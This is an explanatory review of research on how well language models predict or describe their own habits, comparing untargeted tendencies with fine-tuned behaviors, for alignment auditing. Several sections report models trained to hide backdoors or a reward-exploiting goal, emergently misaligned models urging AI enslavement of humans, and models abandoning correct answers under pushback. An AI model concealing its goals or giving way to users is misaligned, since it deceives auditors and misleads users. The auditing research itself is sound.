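# How Well Language Models Predict Tendencies They Were Not Deliberately Trained to Have

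## What it means for a model to predict its own tendencies

Large language models, the neural networks that generate text for chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have habits that nobody planned. For example, an assistant may pick the same number most of the time when asked for a random one, or abandon a correct answer because the user objected to it. In a small number of studies, researchers ask models to predict or describe such habits, then compare the answers with what the models do. Other studies do the same for behaviors deliberately trained into a model. Researchers have not settled whether models know their unplanned habits less well than the trained ones, partly because it is hard to define and measure what a model "knows" about its habits.

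### What training leaves behind

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to continue documents such as news articles, computer code and conversations from internet forums, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains. The resulting base model has picked up regularities in the text, including stock associations, favorite examples and some human-like errors of judgment.

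Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. They may then add preference training, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. This process gives the model a manner of answering, and it also produces side effects of whatever the examples and rewards happened to favor.

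Narrow fine-tuning is a much smaller extra round of training. Researchers take a finished chat model and train it on, say, a few thousand examples of one behavior. Often they train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, while the original weights stay fixed. The model learns a specific behavior, which the researchers know because they designed the examples.

An **untargeted tendency** is a regularity in a model's behavior that comes from pretraining or ordinary post-training without anyone deliberately training it. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Olmo-3-7B to choose a random popular butterfly. The base version, before any post-training, answered "Monarch" in 93% of samples, and the version after supervised fine-tuning did so in all 30. Post-training can also create such a tendency. OpenAI's *Where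 the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave higher scores to metaphors with creatures. The habit then spread to responses without that personality. It counts as untargeted because OpenAI did not intend the reward to encourage it. Claude's warm tone does not count, since Anthropic trains for it.

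An **implanted behavior** is one that researchers deliberately give a model by fine-tuning it on examples. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 made-up agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent chose according to randomly drawn preferences, which the training data did not state. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation.

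Sheshadri and colleagues built their models for alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviors in AI systems. Implanting behaviors gives auditors the test cases with known answers that they need, but many of the tendencies they want to catch in practice arise without anyone implanting them. The fine-tuned models often readily admitted their behavior when asked, which Sheshadri and colleagues considered unrealistic. If models are worse at describing tendencies that nobody implanted, asking them about their behavior will look like a better auditing method in the laboratory than it is in practice.

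### Pretraining or post-training?

Untargeted tendencies can have two origins, and researchers seldom have the access needed to tell them apart. It was possible for the butterfly because Olmo's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at each stage of training. The same checkpoints show a different history for numbers. When asked for a random number, the base model always answered 1, while the fine-tuned model answered 42 in 73% of samples, and the fine-tuning data contain an example in which the assistant picks 42. Vo and colleagues could not trace most of the biases they found to any single training example.

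They also tested the model on 4,442 prompts that ask for an arbitrary choice, and called it biased on a prompt if one answer made up more than 65% of the samples. The base model was biased on 17.8% of prompts. The share rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Biases that persisted when the question was posed as an everyday situation, such as which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation, grew far less, from 9.8% to 12.6%. So in this model, most of the biases that persist across wordings date from pretraining, and post-training mainly added biases that depend on the wording.

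Other tendencies, such as cognitive biases, seem to come mainly from pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 of these biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models and fine-tuned each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. Models with the same pretraining ended up with more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

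Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found the opposite for a different tendency, giving up a correct answer because of a misleading cue in the prompt. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did this on 11 test items, and the chat version did it on about 5,950. Three other model families showed the same pattern, but the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave up correct answers more often than its chat version. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the tendency may have come from this use of chat models, though they could not test this. If they are right, pretraining and post-training are becoming harder to separate, because pretraining data can carry habits that an older model acquired in post-training.

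Researchers usually cannot tell which training stage produced the tendency they ask a model about, because nearly all studies of self-knowledge test post-trained chat models, and outsiders cannot access the base versions of many commercial models. Questioning base models would not be a simple fix, because there is some reason to doubt their answers about themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into the internal activity of Gemma3-27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The base version claimed a detection in about 40% of trials with an insertion and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a concept had been inserted. OLMo-3.1-32B could distinguish the two kinds of trial only after preference training. The experiment tested momentary internal states, and habits may be different. A more promising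 design would measure the tendency in the base checkpoint and ask the chat version about it.

### Ways of asking

A **self-report** is any statement a model makes about its own behavior, values or reasons. A **self-prediction** is a self-report in which the model forecasts its own behavior without seeing it, and researchers score the forecast against what the model does. Studies of self-prediction use five main formats.

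In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model hypothetical questions about a single response. They put a prompt inside a question of the form "Suppose you were asked the following", then asked for the second character of the model's output, or whether the output would be an even number. They got the true answer by running the prompt in a separate conversation. They asked for a property because a model could answer a question about its whole output by ignoring the hypothetical framing and just responding to the prompt. They also ruled out written reasoning, so the model could not write the response down first and then read the property off.

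In a questionnaire, the model rates statements borrowed from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses the form "I see myself as someone who...", with answers from 1 to 5. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned items such as "I am quick to express an opinion" into situations in which a user wants advice on choosing between two courses of action. They could then compare a model's ratings with what it recommends.

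A model can predict a tendency by estimating its rate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, described a type of situation and asked models in how many of 100 "situations like this" they would take a given action. The answer is a percentage, so it can be compared directly with the measured rate of that action.

A model can report an attribute weight, which is how strongly one feature of an option influences a choice. In the condo study, each option had five attributes, including ceiling height. An agent scored each option by multiplying each attribute's value by its weight and adding the results, then chose the option with the higher score. Plunkett and colleagues asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Separately, they had it make new choices and used logistic regression to find the weights that best account for those choices.

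In a *free description*, the researcher asks the model an open question about its behavior, and a person or a second model judges whether the reply names the right tendency. This format is the closest to what an auditor would do, but it is the hardest to score on a fine scale.

The formats test different abilities. A model might be able to predict its answer to one prompt but not how often it gives in to users across a whole subject. Ratings are also hard to check, because a "4 out of 5" for being quick to express an opinion doesn't correspond to a definite frequency of behavior. The researcher has to decide which behavior would confirm the rating, and a mismatch may reflect that decision as much as the model's ignorance.

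### Scoring the answers

The usual score for predictions about single responses is accuracy, the share that are correct. It needs a baseline because a predictor can score well without any insight into the individual prompt. If 80% of a model's numerical answers are even, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues count a self-prediction as a failure unless it beats this strategy of always predicting the most common answer.

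For rates there are three common scores. The Pearson correlation, r, measures whether forecasts rise and fall in step with behavior; it runs from −1 to 1. With forecasts p and measured rates m, and averages p̄ and m̄, it is

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²].

The average error (formally, mean absolute error) is the average distance between the forecast p and the measurement m, whether the forecast is too high or too low. The signed error is the average of p − m, so a negative value means that the model understates the behavior on average.

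An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose a model gives up correct answers under pushback in 10% of cases in arithmetic, 30% in history and 50% in law. Here are three sets of forecasts it might give:

| Forecasts (arithmetic, history, law) | Correlation | Average error | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0% | undefined | 30 points | −30 points |
| 5%, 15%, 25% | 1 | 15 points | −15 points |
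| 50%, 30%, 10% | −1 | 26.7 points | 0 |

In the second row, the measured rates are 20 points below, at and 20 points above their average of 30, and the forecasts are 10 below, at and 10 above their average of 15. The numerator is therefore (−10)(−20) + 0 + (10)(20) = 400, and the denominator is √(200 × 800) = 400, so r = 1. The correlation is perfect even though every forecast is half the true rate, because multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change r. In the first row, every forecast equals the forecasts' average, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and r is undefined. In the third row, the forecasts have no overall bias but put the rates in exactly the reverse order.

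When asked how often it would cave to pushback in different subjects, Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every one. Blandfort and Pawar score constant forecasts like this as a correlation of zero because they don't rank the subjects. This is a sensible convention, but it means that a zero in their averages can come either from a model that gave the same forecast throughout or from one whose forecasts varied but were unrelated to its behavior. Correlations are also harder to interpret when there are few conditions. With only three subjects, a model that orders its forecasts at random gets the order right one time in six. Measured rates also contain random error, which limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach (the noise ceiling).

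Average and signed error only make sense when the forecast and the behavior are measured on the same scale. Questionnaire ratings use a different scale from the behavior, so studies that rely on them have to test whether higher ratings go with more of the behavior.

### Right answers without self-knowledge

Suppose the model in the example had forecast 10%, 30% and 50% exactly. It would get the same score whether it had some internal access to its own dispositions or had learned from text about chatbots in its training data that AI systems give way more easily on law than on arithmetic, and applied this to itself.

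In a plainer case from Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o can truthfully state that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, probably because its training data or its prompt contained that fact. Lindsey (2025) distinguishes accuracy from grounding in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A grounded report depends causally on what it describes, so a different internal state would have led to a different report. If a model says it is a transformer because developers trained it to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded.

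Researchers look for **privileged access**, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The usual test is **cross-prediction**, in which a second model predicts the first one's behavior. Binder and colleagues trained the second model on examples of the first model's behavior, and counted it as evidence of privileged access if the first model still predicted itself better. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same standard to a smaller task, in which a model reads a prompt and a generated sentence and judges how much randomness the generating model's settings allowed. A check that takes less work is the generic-subject question, in which researchers ask the model about capable AI systems in general instead of about itself. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for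 privileged access mixed.

An auditor may not care where a correct forecast came from unless the model under audit differs from its peers. A forecast based on general knowledge of AI systems will miss those differences.

General knowledge also helps models predict some tendencies more than others. Plunkett and colleagues drew their weights at random, so their condo buyer was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense couldn't help a model predict which. Common sense probably does help with the butterfly. Vo and colleagues cite earlier work in which different models converged on similar answers, so a model that roughly knows what chatbots tend to pick could often be right about itself. Raw accuracy can therefore overstate how well models know their untargeted tendencies, and a comparison with implanted behaviors has to allow for that.

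## The point of comparison: how well models describe implanted behaviors

The best-known evidence that models can describe what fine-tuning taught them comes from *Tell me about yourself*, by Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior that included no description of it, then asked the models about themselves. The models often answered correctly. Later studies with other behaviors, models and questions had much less success, so there is no single level of accuracy to compare with models' accuracy on untargeted tendencies.

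### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

The first behavior was a preference for risk. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the training data as choices that favored the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The data did not include words like "risk". The trained model took more risks and described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

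For the second behavior, the researchers collected 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked the trained model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that a model with this training can also state outright, "The code I write is insecure."

The third was a word game called Make Me Say. The model chats with someone who doesn't know about the game, and tries to get them to say a target word such as "ring". The model wins if the other player says the word, it never says the word itself, and the other player can't guess the word afterwards. To describe this behavior, the model has to name a word that it avoided throughout the games.

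Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models:

| Behavior | Model | Example question | Share of answers that fit the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 0.82 |
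| Word game | Gemma-2-27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 0.72 for "ring", 0.68 for "spring" |

Bozoukov and colleagues provide a partial baseline for these shares. They isolated the change in internal activity associated with one behavior, added it to a model, and asked it about the other behavior. The share of fitting answers was only 0.10 to 0.22. Fine-tuning on risky choices therefore doesn't simply make a model more likely to report writing bad code.

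These questions give a lot away, however, because someone who asks whether a model writes secure or insecure code already suspects the problem. Betley and colleagues came closer to a real discovery when they asked the insecure-code model to rate its own alignment, or how well it conforms to human values. According to Quanta Magazine, it gave itself 40 out of 100, although its training had covered only code. The rating led the researchers to look for other misconduct, and they found that the model sometimes called for AIs to enslave humans or suggested killing a spouse. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set. Researchers now use the term emergent misalignment for cases where narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Nobody had intended or expected this side effect, and the model's self-rating pointed to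 it before anyone had measured it. This is a single case, but it is one of the more encouraging ones for auditors.

### Behaviors that depend on a trigger

Betley and colleagues had weaker results with backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word. According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues gave the model a bad response, asked it to write a prompt that would produce it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger did not appear.

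The usual explanation is the reversal curse. A model that learns "A leads to B" often cannot infer A from B, and backdoor training always presents the trigger before the misbehavior. Adding training examples in reverse order helped GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Shen and colleagues tried this on two models about a tenth the size of Llama-3.1-70B. They scored the overlap between the guessed and true triggers from 0 to 1, keeping the best of up to 200 guesses. Both models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and only 0.02 and 0.042 after reversal training.

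*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether Gemma 3 12B could report having a backdoor, an easier task than naming the trigger. The researchers trained the model to take risks when a trigger was present and play safe otherwise, and it did so almost perfectly on new examples. But its answers about whether it had a backdoor were less accurate than the original model's. When trained to take risks with or without a trigger, Gemma 3 12B could report its preference for risk.

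Many untargeted tendencies are conditional too. Most of the biases that post-training added to Olmo depended on how the prompt was worded, and how readily a model gives in to users can vary by subject. If a model fails to describe such a tendency, the reason may be that the tendency is conditional, rather than that nobody implanted it. Backdoor results probably understate how well models can describe these tendencies, though, because an arbitrary code word is harder to guess than a condition like "legal questions".

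### Self-ratings that follow a change in behavior

If a model's self-rating reflects its behavior, it should change when the behavior does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, both of which cause emergent misalignment. Then they tried to reverse the misalignment by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

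At each stage, the researchers gave the model 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and a judge model scored the most harmful of the ten replies to each prompt. They also had the model rate itself in four ways. These included choosing between "harmless" and "harmful", giving a number, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits. The harm score and the self-rating both run from 0 to 1. Before any fine-tuning, the models averaged 0.07 for measured harm and 0.04 for self-rated misalignment.

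| Training data | Measured harm after harmful training | Self-rated harm after harmful training | Measured harm after realignment | Self-rated harm after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models rated themselves as more harmful after the harmful training and less harmful after realignment. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harm (a correlation that uses only the order of the scores) was 0.79. The code models showed weaker effects than the trivia models on both measures. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that code training misaligned the models less, and note that code models often replied with irrelevant programming instructions.

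The two scales are not equivalent, so the closeness of 0.62 and 0.71 doesn't mean that the trivia models' self-ratings were nearly right. Comparing the changes is more informative. Realignment cut the trivia models' self-rated harm by 77% but their measured harm by only 39%. This suggests that the self-ratings reflected the models becoming harmful more accurately than they reflected how much harm remained after realignment. The remaining harm was mainly in the two smaller sizes, since the full-size trivia model's measured harm fell to 0.18.

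In a follow-up study, how models described themselves depended heavily on their training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet the security and legal models gave at least one harmful reply in ten to 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively, as often as the models that identified as misaligned, so a lower degree of misalignment can't explain why they described themselves differently.

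Even these three models showed some awareness of their misalignment on the rating scales that Vaugrante and colleagues used, scoring themselves at 0.28 to 0.41, against 0.04 for the untuned model. So the same model's answers can seem to acknowledge its misalignment or deny it, depending on the question. All six models were also poor at predicting how harmful a judge would find their next reply. They guessed too high for replies that turned out harmless and too low for harmful ones.

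A model could also rate itself correctly without any access to its internal states, as Weckauff and colleagues point out. Harmful training may teach it to play a malicious character, and such a character would call itself malicious. The answer would still be useful to an auditor, but it would not help with a habit that isn't tied to a recognizable character, such as picking 42. Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning may be harder for models to report. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) ran tests drawing on 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models. They found that models' reports of unintended changes in their safety were less accurate than always guessing the most common answer would have been.

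### Learning a behavior without being able to report it

Models can also learn an implanted behavior well but describe it badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended the condo study of Plunkett and colleagues to open Qwen3 models. At an early checkpoint of the 32B model, the attribute weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with those behind its choices. At a later checkpoint these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included self-reports. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative correlations between their reports and their choices, so they tended to report higher weights for attributes that counted less in their choices. Two studies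 of the same implanted behavior could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one trained its model for longer or used a larger one.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found a more puzzling failure. He trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five ingredients: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One version learned from corrected recipes and the other from a reward for leaving the ingredients out. Both versions listed none of the five for about 90% of dishes, compared with 4% before training. Agarwal then asked the models which ingredients a traditional chef would use that they would avoid. The untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five ingredients, more than the model trained on corrected recipes (0.16) or the one trained by reward (0.07).

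The training probably suppressed the names of the banned ingredients, so the models couldn't list an ingredient such as butter among the things they avoid. It is less likely that the training made them know less about the ban than a model without one. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in the dish, the untrained model named at least one banned ingredient 93% of the time, and the trained models did so only 36% and 14% of the time.

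Agarwal also reports that the model predicted its use of individual ingredients with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on each ingredient's average rate. He concludes that the model can access the information but can't list it on request. The 87.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, because the model left out garlic in only 19% of the recipes used to calculate it. The figure can hardly describe a model that follows the ban in 90% of dishes.

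### Training models to describe themselves

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train the missing skill directly. An introspection adapter is meant to make a fine-tuned model state what its fine-tuning taught it. They built it as follows:

1. They took one original model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and made hundreds of copies, each with its own fine-tuned behavior. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, another always buys the cheapest home, and another plays down fire risks. To produce the training examples, they usually instructed the original model to show the behavior and kept the replies that did.
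2. For each copy, they wrote general questions about its behavior and paired them with correct first-person answers, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. They attached the same new adapter to one copy after another and trained it to make that copy's correct answer more likely. The weights of the original model and of each copy's behavior stayed fixed.
4. They let the adapter answer questions on copies that it had not seen, had a judge model score the answers, and trained it to prefer accurate answers to invented ones.
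5. They attached the finished adapter to new fine-tuned models and asked about their behavior.

In symbols, if M is the original model, Δᵢ the weights that implant behavior i, and A the shared adapter, step 3 minimizes the average of

−log P(correct answer about behavior i | question, M + Δᵢ + A),

and changes only A. Because A is the same for every copy and the questions are general, A cannot store one right answer for all of them. The difference between one copy's answer and another's has to come from Δᵢ.

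Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of three sizes stated their implanted behavior in under 10% of answers, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest. With an adapter trained for each size, the rate on held-out behaviors was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). Shenoy and colleagues take this to mean that the information was already in the models and only had to be elicited. They do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

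The rate without the adapter is far below the 0.82 to 1.00 for insecure code and risky choices, but the questions differ too. Shenoy and colleagues asked, for example, whether the model had unusual characteristics that it displayed only for certain prompts. A model might well answer "secure or insecure?" correctly but not mention its code when asked about unusual characteristics.

Some of the other test models had been trained not to disclose what they had learned, so their failure to describe it doesn't show whether they could. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. They had also trained it specifically not to disclose that goal. Across 100 questions, it admitted 2 of its 52 behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the goal. Sheshadri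 and colleagues had likewise trained the 56 AuditBench models in this test not to confess. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described the right behavior at least once.

For these models, a low rate without the adapter mostly measures how well the concealment training worked and is weak evidence about their self-knowledge. The Qwen3 copies had no such training, so their figure of under 10% is the better comparison for untargeted tendencies, which models are not usually trained to hide.

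The adapter often gives false answers. It tends to report the behaviors from its training even when the model lacks them, especially when it is attached to the original model. In a smaller test, rates were lower for behaviors already present in the original model than for newly implanted ones.

### The same adapter on other behaviors

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the introspection-adapter method on seven implanted behaviors in Qwen3-14B. They asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers named the behavior. The success rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00.

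The adapter always succeeded with a model that works French phrases into its English when the prompt contains some French, but never with a similar model that switches to French after a code word. It also scored 1.00 for a model that formats replies like a computer terminal, and close to zero for one that phrases things as requests for cooperation. In these two failures, at least 99% of the answers confidently described a behavior the model did not have.

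Scores from this method depend partly on the adapter, not only on the model's ability to describe its behavior. The perfect scores may be inflated, because both behaviors fell into the training portion when Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed how the adapter's makers had probably divided their data. The method is also sensitive to technical details. With the French phrases, changing only the model's fine-tuning settings lowered the success rate from nearly perfect to almost zero.

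Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate adapter for each model. It finds how the model's internal activity differs between its fine-tuning data and neutral prompts, then trains the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. This produced some correct answers for every behavior and reduced invented answers from 59% to 29% of the total. But the method needs the fine-tuning data, and an untargeted tendency seldom has a small dataset of its own.

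They also fine-tuned a control model on ordinary instructions, which only strengthened its existing habit of giving thorough answers. Without any adapter, it mentioned this habit in reply to 55% of the questions, while for three of the hidden behaviors, the model trained to have the behavior never described it correctly. This doesn't show that models know their existing tendencies better than implanted ones, since almost any chatbot might call itself thorough.

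### The range to compare with

The results for implanted behaviors depend so heavily on the type of question that an average over them would mean little.

| What the model has to do | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between stated alternatives | 0% correct (harmful models choosing the aligned AI) | 100% (risky choices) |
| Report attribute weights | Negative correlation (4B and 8B models) | Correlation of 0.83 (32B model) |
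| Describe a behavior in reply to a general question, without an adapter | 0% (three hidden behaviors) | Under 10% in Qwen3 copies; higher in models that confess readily |
| Do the same with an introspection adapter | 0% of questions | 100% of questions |

Researchers should compare an untargeted tendency with an implanted behavior that is equally conditional, using the same kind of question and a model of similar size. For attribute weights in a large model, the benchmark is a correlation of about 0.8. The benchmark for general questions is far lower. A model that mentions an untargeted tendency in 5% of its answers may be doing no worse than the Qwen3 copies did with behaviors researchers had just trained into them.

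## Hypothetical questions about a single response

In the narrowest form of self-prediction, researchers ask a model how it would respond to one prompt. The response often reflects a tendency nobody trained deliberately, such as which country the model adds to an arbitrary list. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) notes that Chen and colleagues tried such hypothetical questions in 2023 and got negative results. Binder and colleagues built the test that most later work copies or disputes, adding self-prediction training and cross-prediction to the hypothetical question.

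### Training models on their own responses

Suppose a researcher shows a model the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", asks for the next country, and gets "Honduras". In a separate conversation, the researcher then asks the model, "Suppose you were asked for the next country in the list Laos, Peru, Fiji. What is the second character of your output?" The right answer for this model is "o", while a model that would have continued with "Kenya" should answer "e".

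Without special training, models did poorly on hypothetical questions about a single response. Binder and colleagues compared each model's predictions with its own responses and with those of other models. Only Llama's predictions clearly fit its own responses better than those of other models, even though the models' responses varied a lot. This result is the most relevant one for an auditor who simply asks a finished chat model about itself.

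The researchers then fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the answer that followed from the model's own recorded response. For the cross-prediction test, they trained a second model on the same examples.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% | 16.7 points |
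| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% | 12.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | about 36.2% | about 13.4 points |

The second model for Llama 70B was GPT-4o, which scored almost 17 points lower than Llama 70B even though it was generally more capable. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.8 points higher than its second model, so the advantage did not appear in every model. The three models that did show the advantage were still wrong on about half the items.

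Although the models were trained to predict only their most likely response, the spread of their predictions over many samples roughly matched the spread of their responses, and matched it better than another model's predictions did. For example, if a model says "Honduras" 60% of the time and "Kenya" 40% of the time, its predictions of the second letter would divide between "o" and "e" in about the same proportion. This result is the closest the study comes to measuring knowledge of a tendency. It doesn't show that the model could state the 60% if asked, because a process that produces one response at a time would give the same spread without representing the rate anywhere.

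In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior after the self-prediction training by fine-tuning it again on different responses to the prompts, with no hypothetical questions. When they repeated the hypothetical questions, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself during the first round would have kept predicting the old behavior. So the predictions depended at least partly on the model's current state, which is what Lindsey means by grounding.

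The model had 30,000 examples of self-prediction for GPT-4o's original behavior and none for this newly implanted one. The difference between 49.4% for the original behavior and 35.4% for the new one therefore doesn't show that models predict implanted behaviors worse.

The training did not always produce a self-prediction advantage. It gave none on prompts that call for longer outputs, or on whether the model would change its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Auditors would care more about that question than about the second letter of a country, because a habit of giving in to users has consequences.

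### Answering silently

*Wrapping a question in a hypothetical feels closer to rephrasing the question*, a comment on the study, objects that the trained models may have learned to ignore the hypothetical. After training, a model might treat the item above as "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji?" It would compute "Honduras" internally and output the "o", much as models can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". It would also predict its own answers better than any other model could, because a model is more likely to repeat its own choice than another model is to make the same one.

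The researchers accept that something like this may be happening, and call it self-simulation. They argue that the hypothetical is not just a rephrasing, because models do poorly on it without training. This doesn't settle the question, because untrained models may do poorly as a result of processing the question as a hypothetical, and the training may stop them from doing so.

A better reply concerns the middle step. Any broadly trained model can supply "Bill Clinton", which is a fact about the world, but "Honduras" is a fact about one model. A second model trained on thousands of the first model's responses still often failed to supply it. The first model therefore uses something that the second lacks, whatever the process is called.

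Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that self-simulation meets the condition of privileged access, but deny that it is introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its internal states *as its own*. A model that judges whether a review is positive also relies on its internal activity, and nobody calls that introspection. Lindsey similarly interprets the evidence as showing that models predict themselves better than other models predict them because they have access to their own learned concepts, but not that they are aware of how they process anything.

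Much of this dispute is about the word "introspection", but the mechanism also has practical importance for untargeted tendencies, because a model that predicts its response by silently producing it doesn't need to know anything about its habits. It could correctly predict "42" every time someone asks for a random number and still be unable to say that it has a favorite number.

Self-simulation is also of limited use to an auditor, who can run the original prompt and see the actual response. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* counts a process as introspection only if it yields more reliable information about internal states than any third party could get with the same or less computation. If the third party may run the model, a self-simulated answer to a short prompt is unlikely to meet this condition. Self-prediction would be more useful where running the prompt is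 expensive or dangerous, such as a long task with access to real systems, but the trained models failed on long outputs.

### Was the second model a fair rival?

The other main objection is that the second model learned about the first from a limited set of records and might have caught up with more of them. Binder and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of examples, and the second model's accuracy leveled off below the first model's accuracy at predicting itself. A simple difference in ability can't explain the advantage either, because Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, and GPT-4o also predicted itself better than a rival model did.

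The self-trained model's advantage may not have come from introspection. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out that two models with different training data or built-in leanings may differ in ways that training on the same examples can't remove. GPT-4o might stop improving because it is bad at imitating Llama's associations, while Llama already has them and needs only to learn the question format. A stricter test would compare the model with a nearly identical one, so that any remaining advantage would have fewer possible causes.

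Studies of other tasks have had mixed results. Singh and colleagues cite *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which concluded that models can explain their own internals better than other models can. They attribute this to architecture, since a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model first has to learn to interpret them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, models trained to predict reactions to edited prompts predicted their own reactions no better than other models did. It also notes that earlier findings conflict on whether models have privileged access to how hints in a prompt affect them. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. None of these tasks involves naming a letter of a response, so the negative results don't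 refute the original finding, but they do limit how far it generalizes.

The training makes the result harder to apply to ordinary models. Singh and colleagues note that fine-tuning can install a new mechanism for one task instead of revealing an existing ability. Fine-tuning can also change the behavior being predicted. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama-3.3-70B similar training, its accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but on one test of demographic bias, its forecasts of rates improved only because the behavior had become more predictable.

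### Questions about grammar

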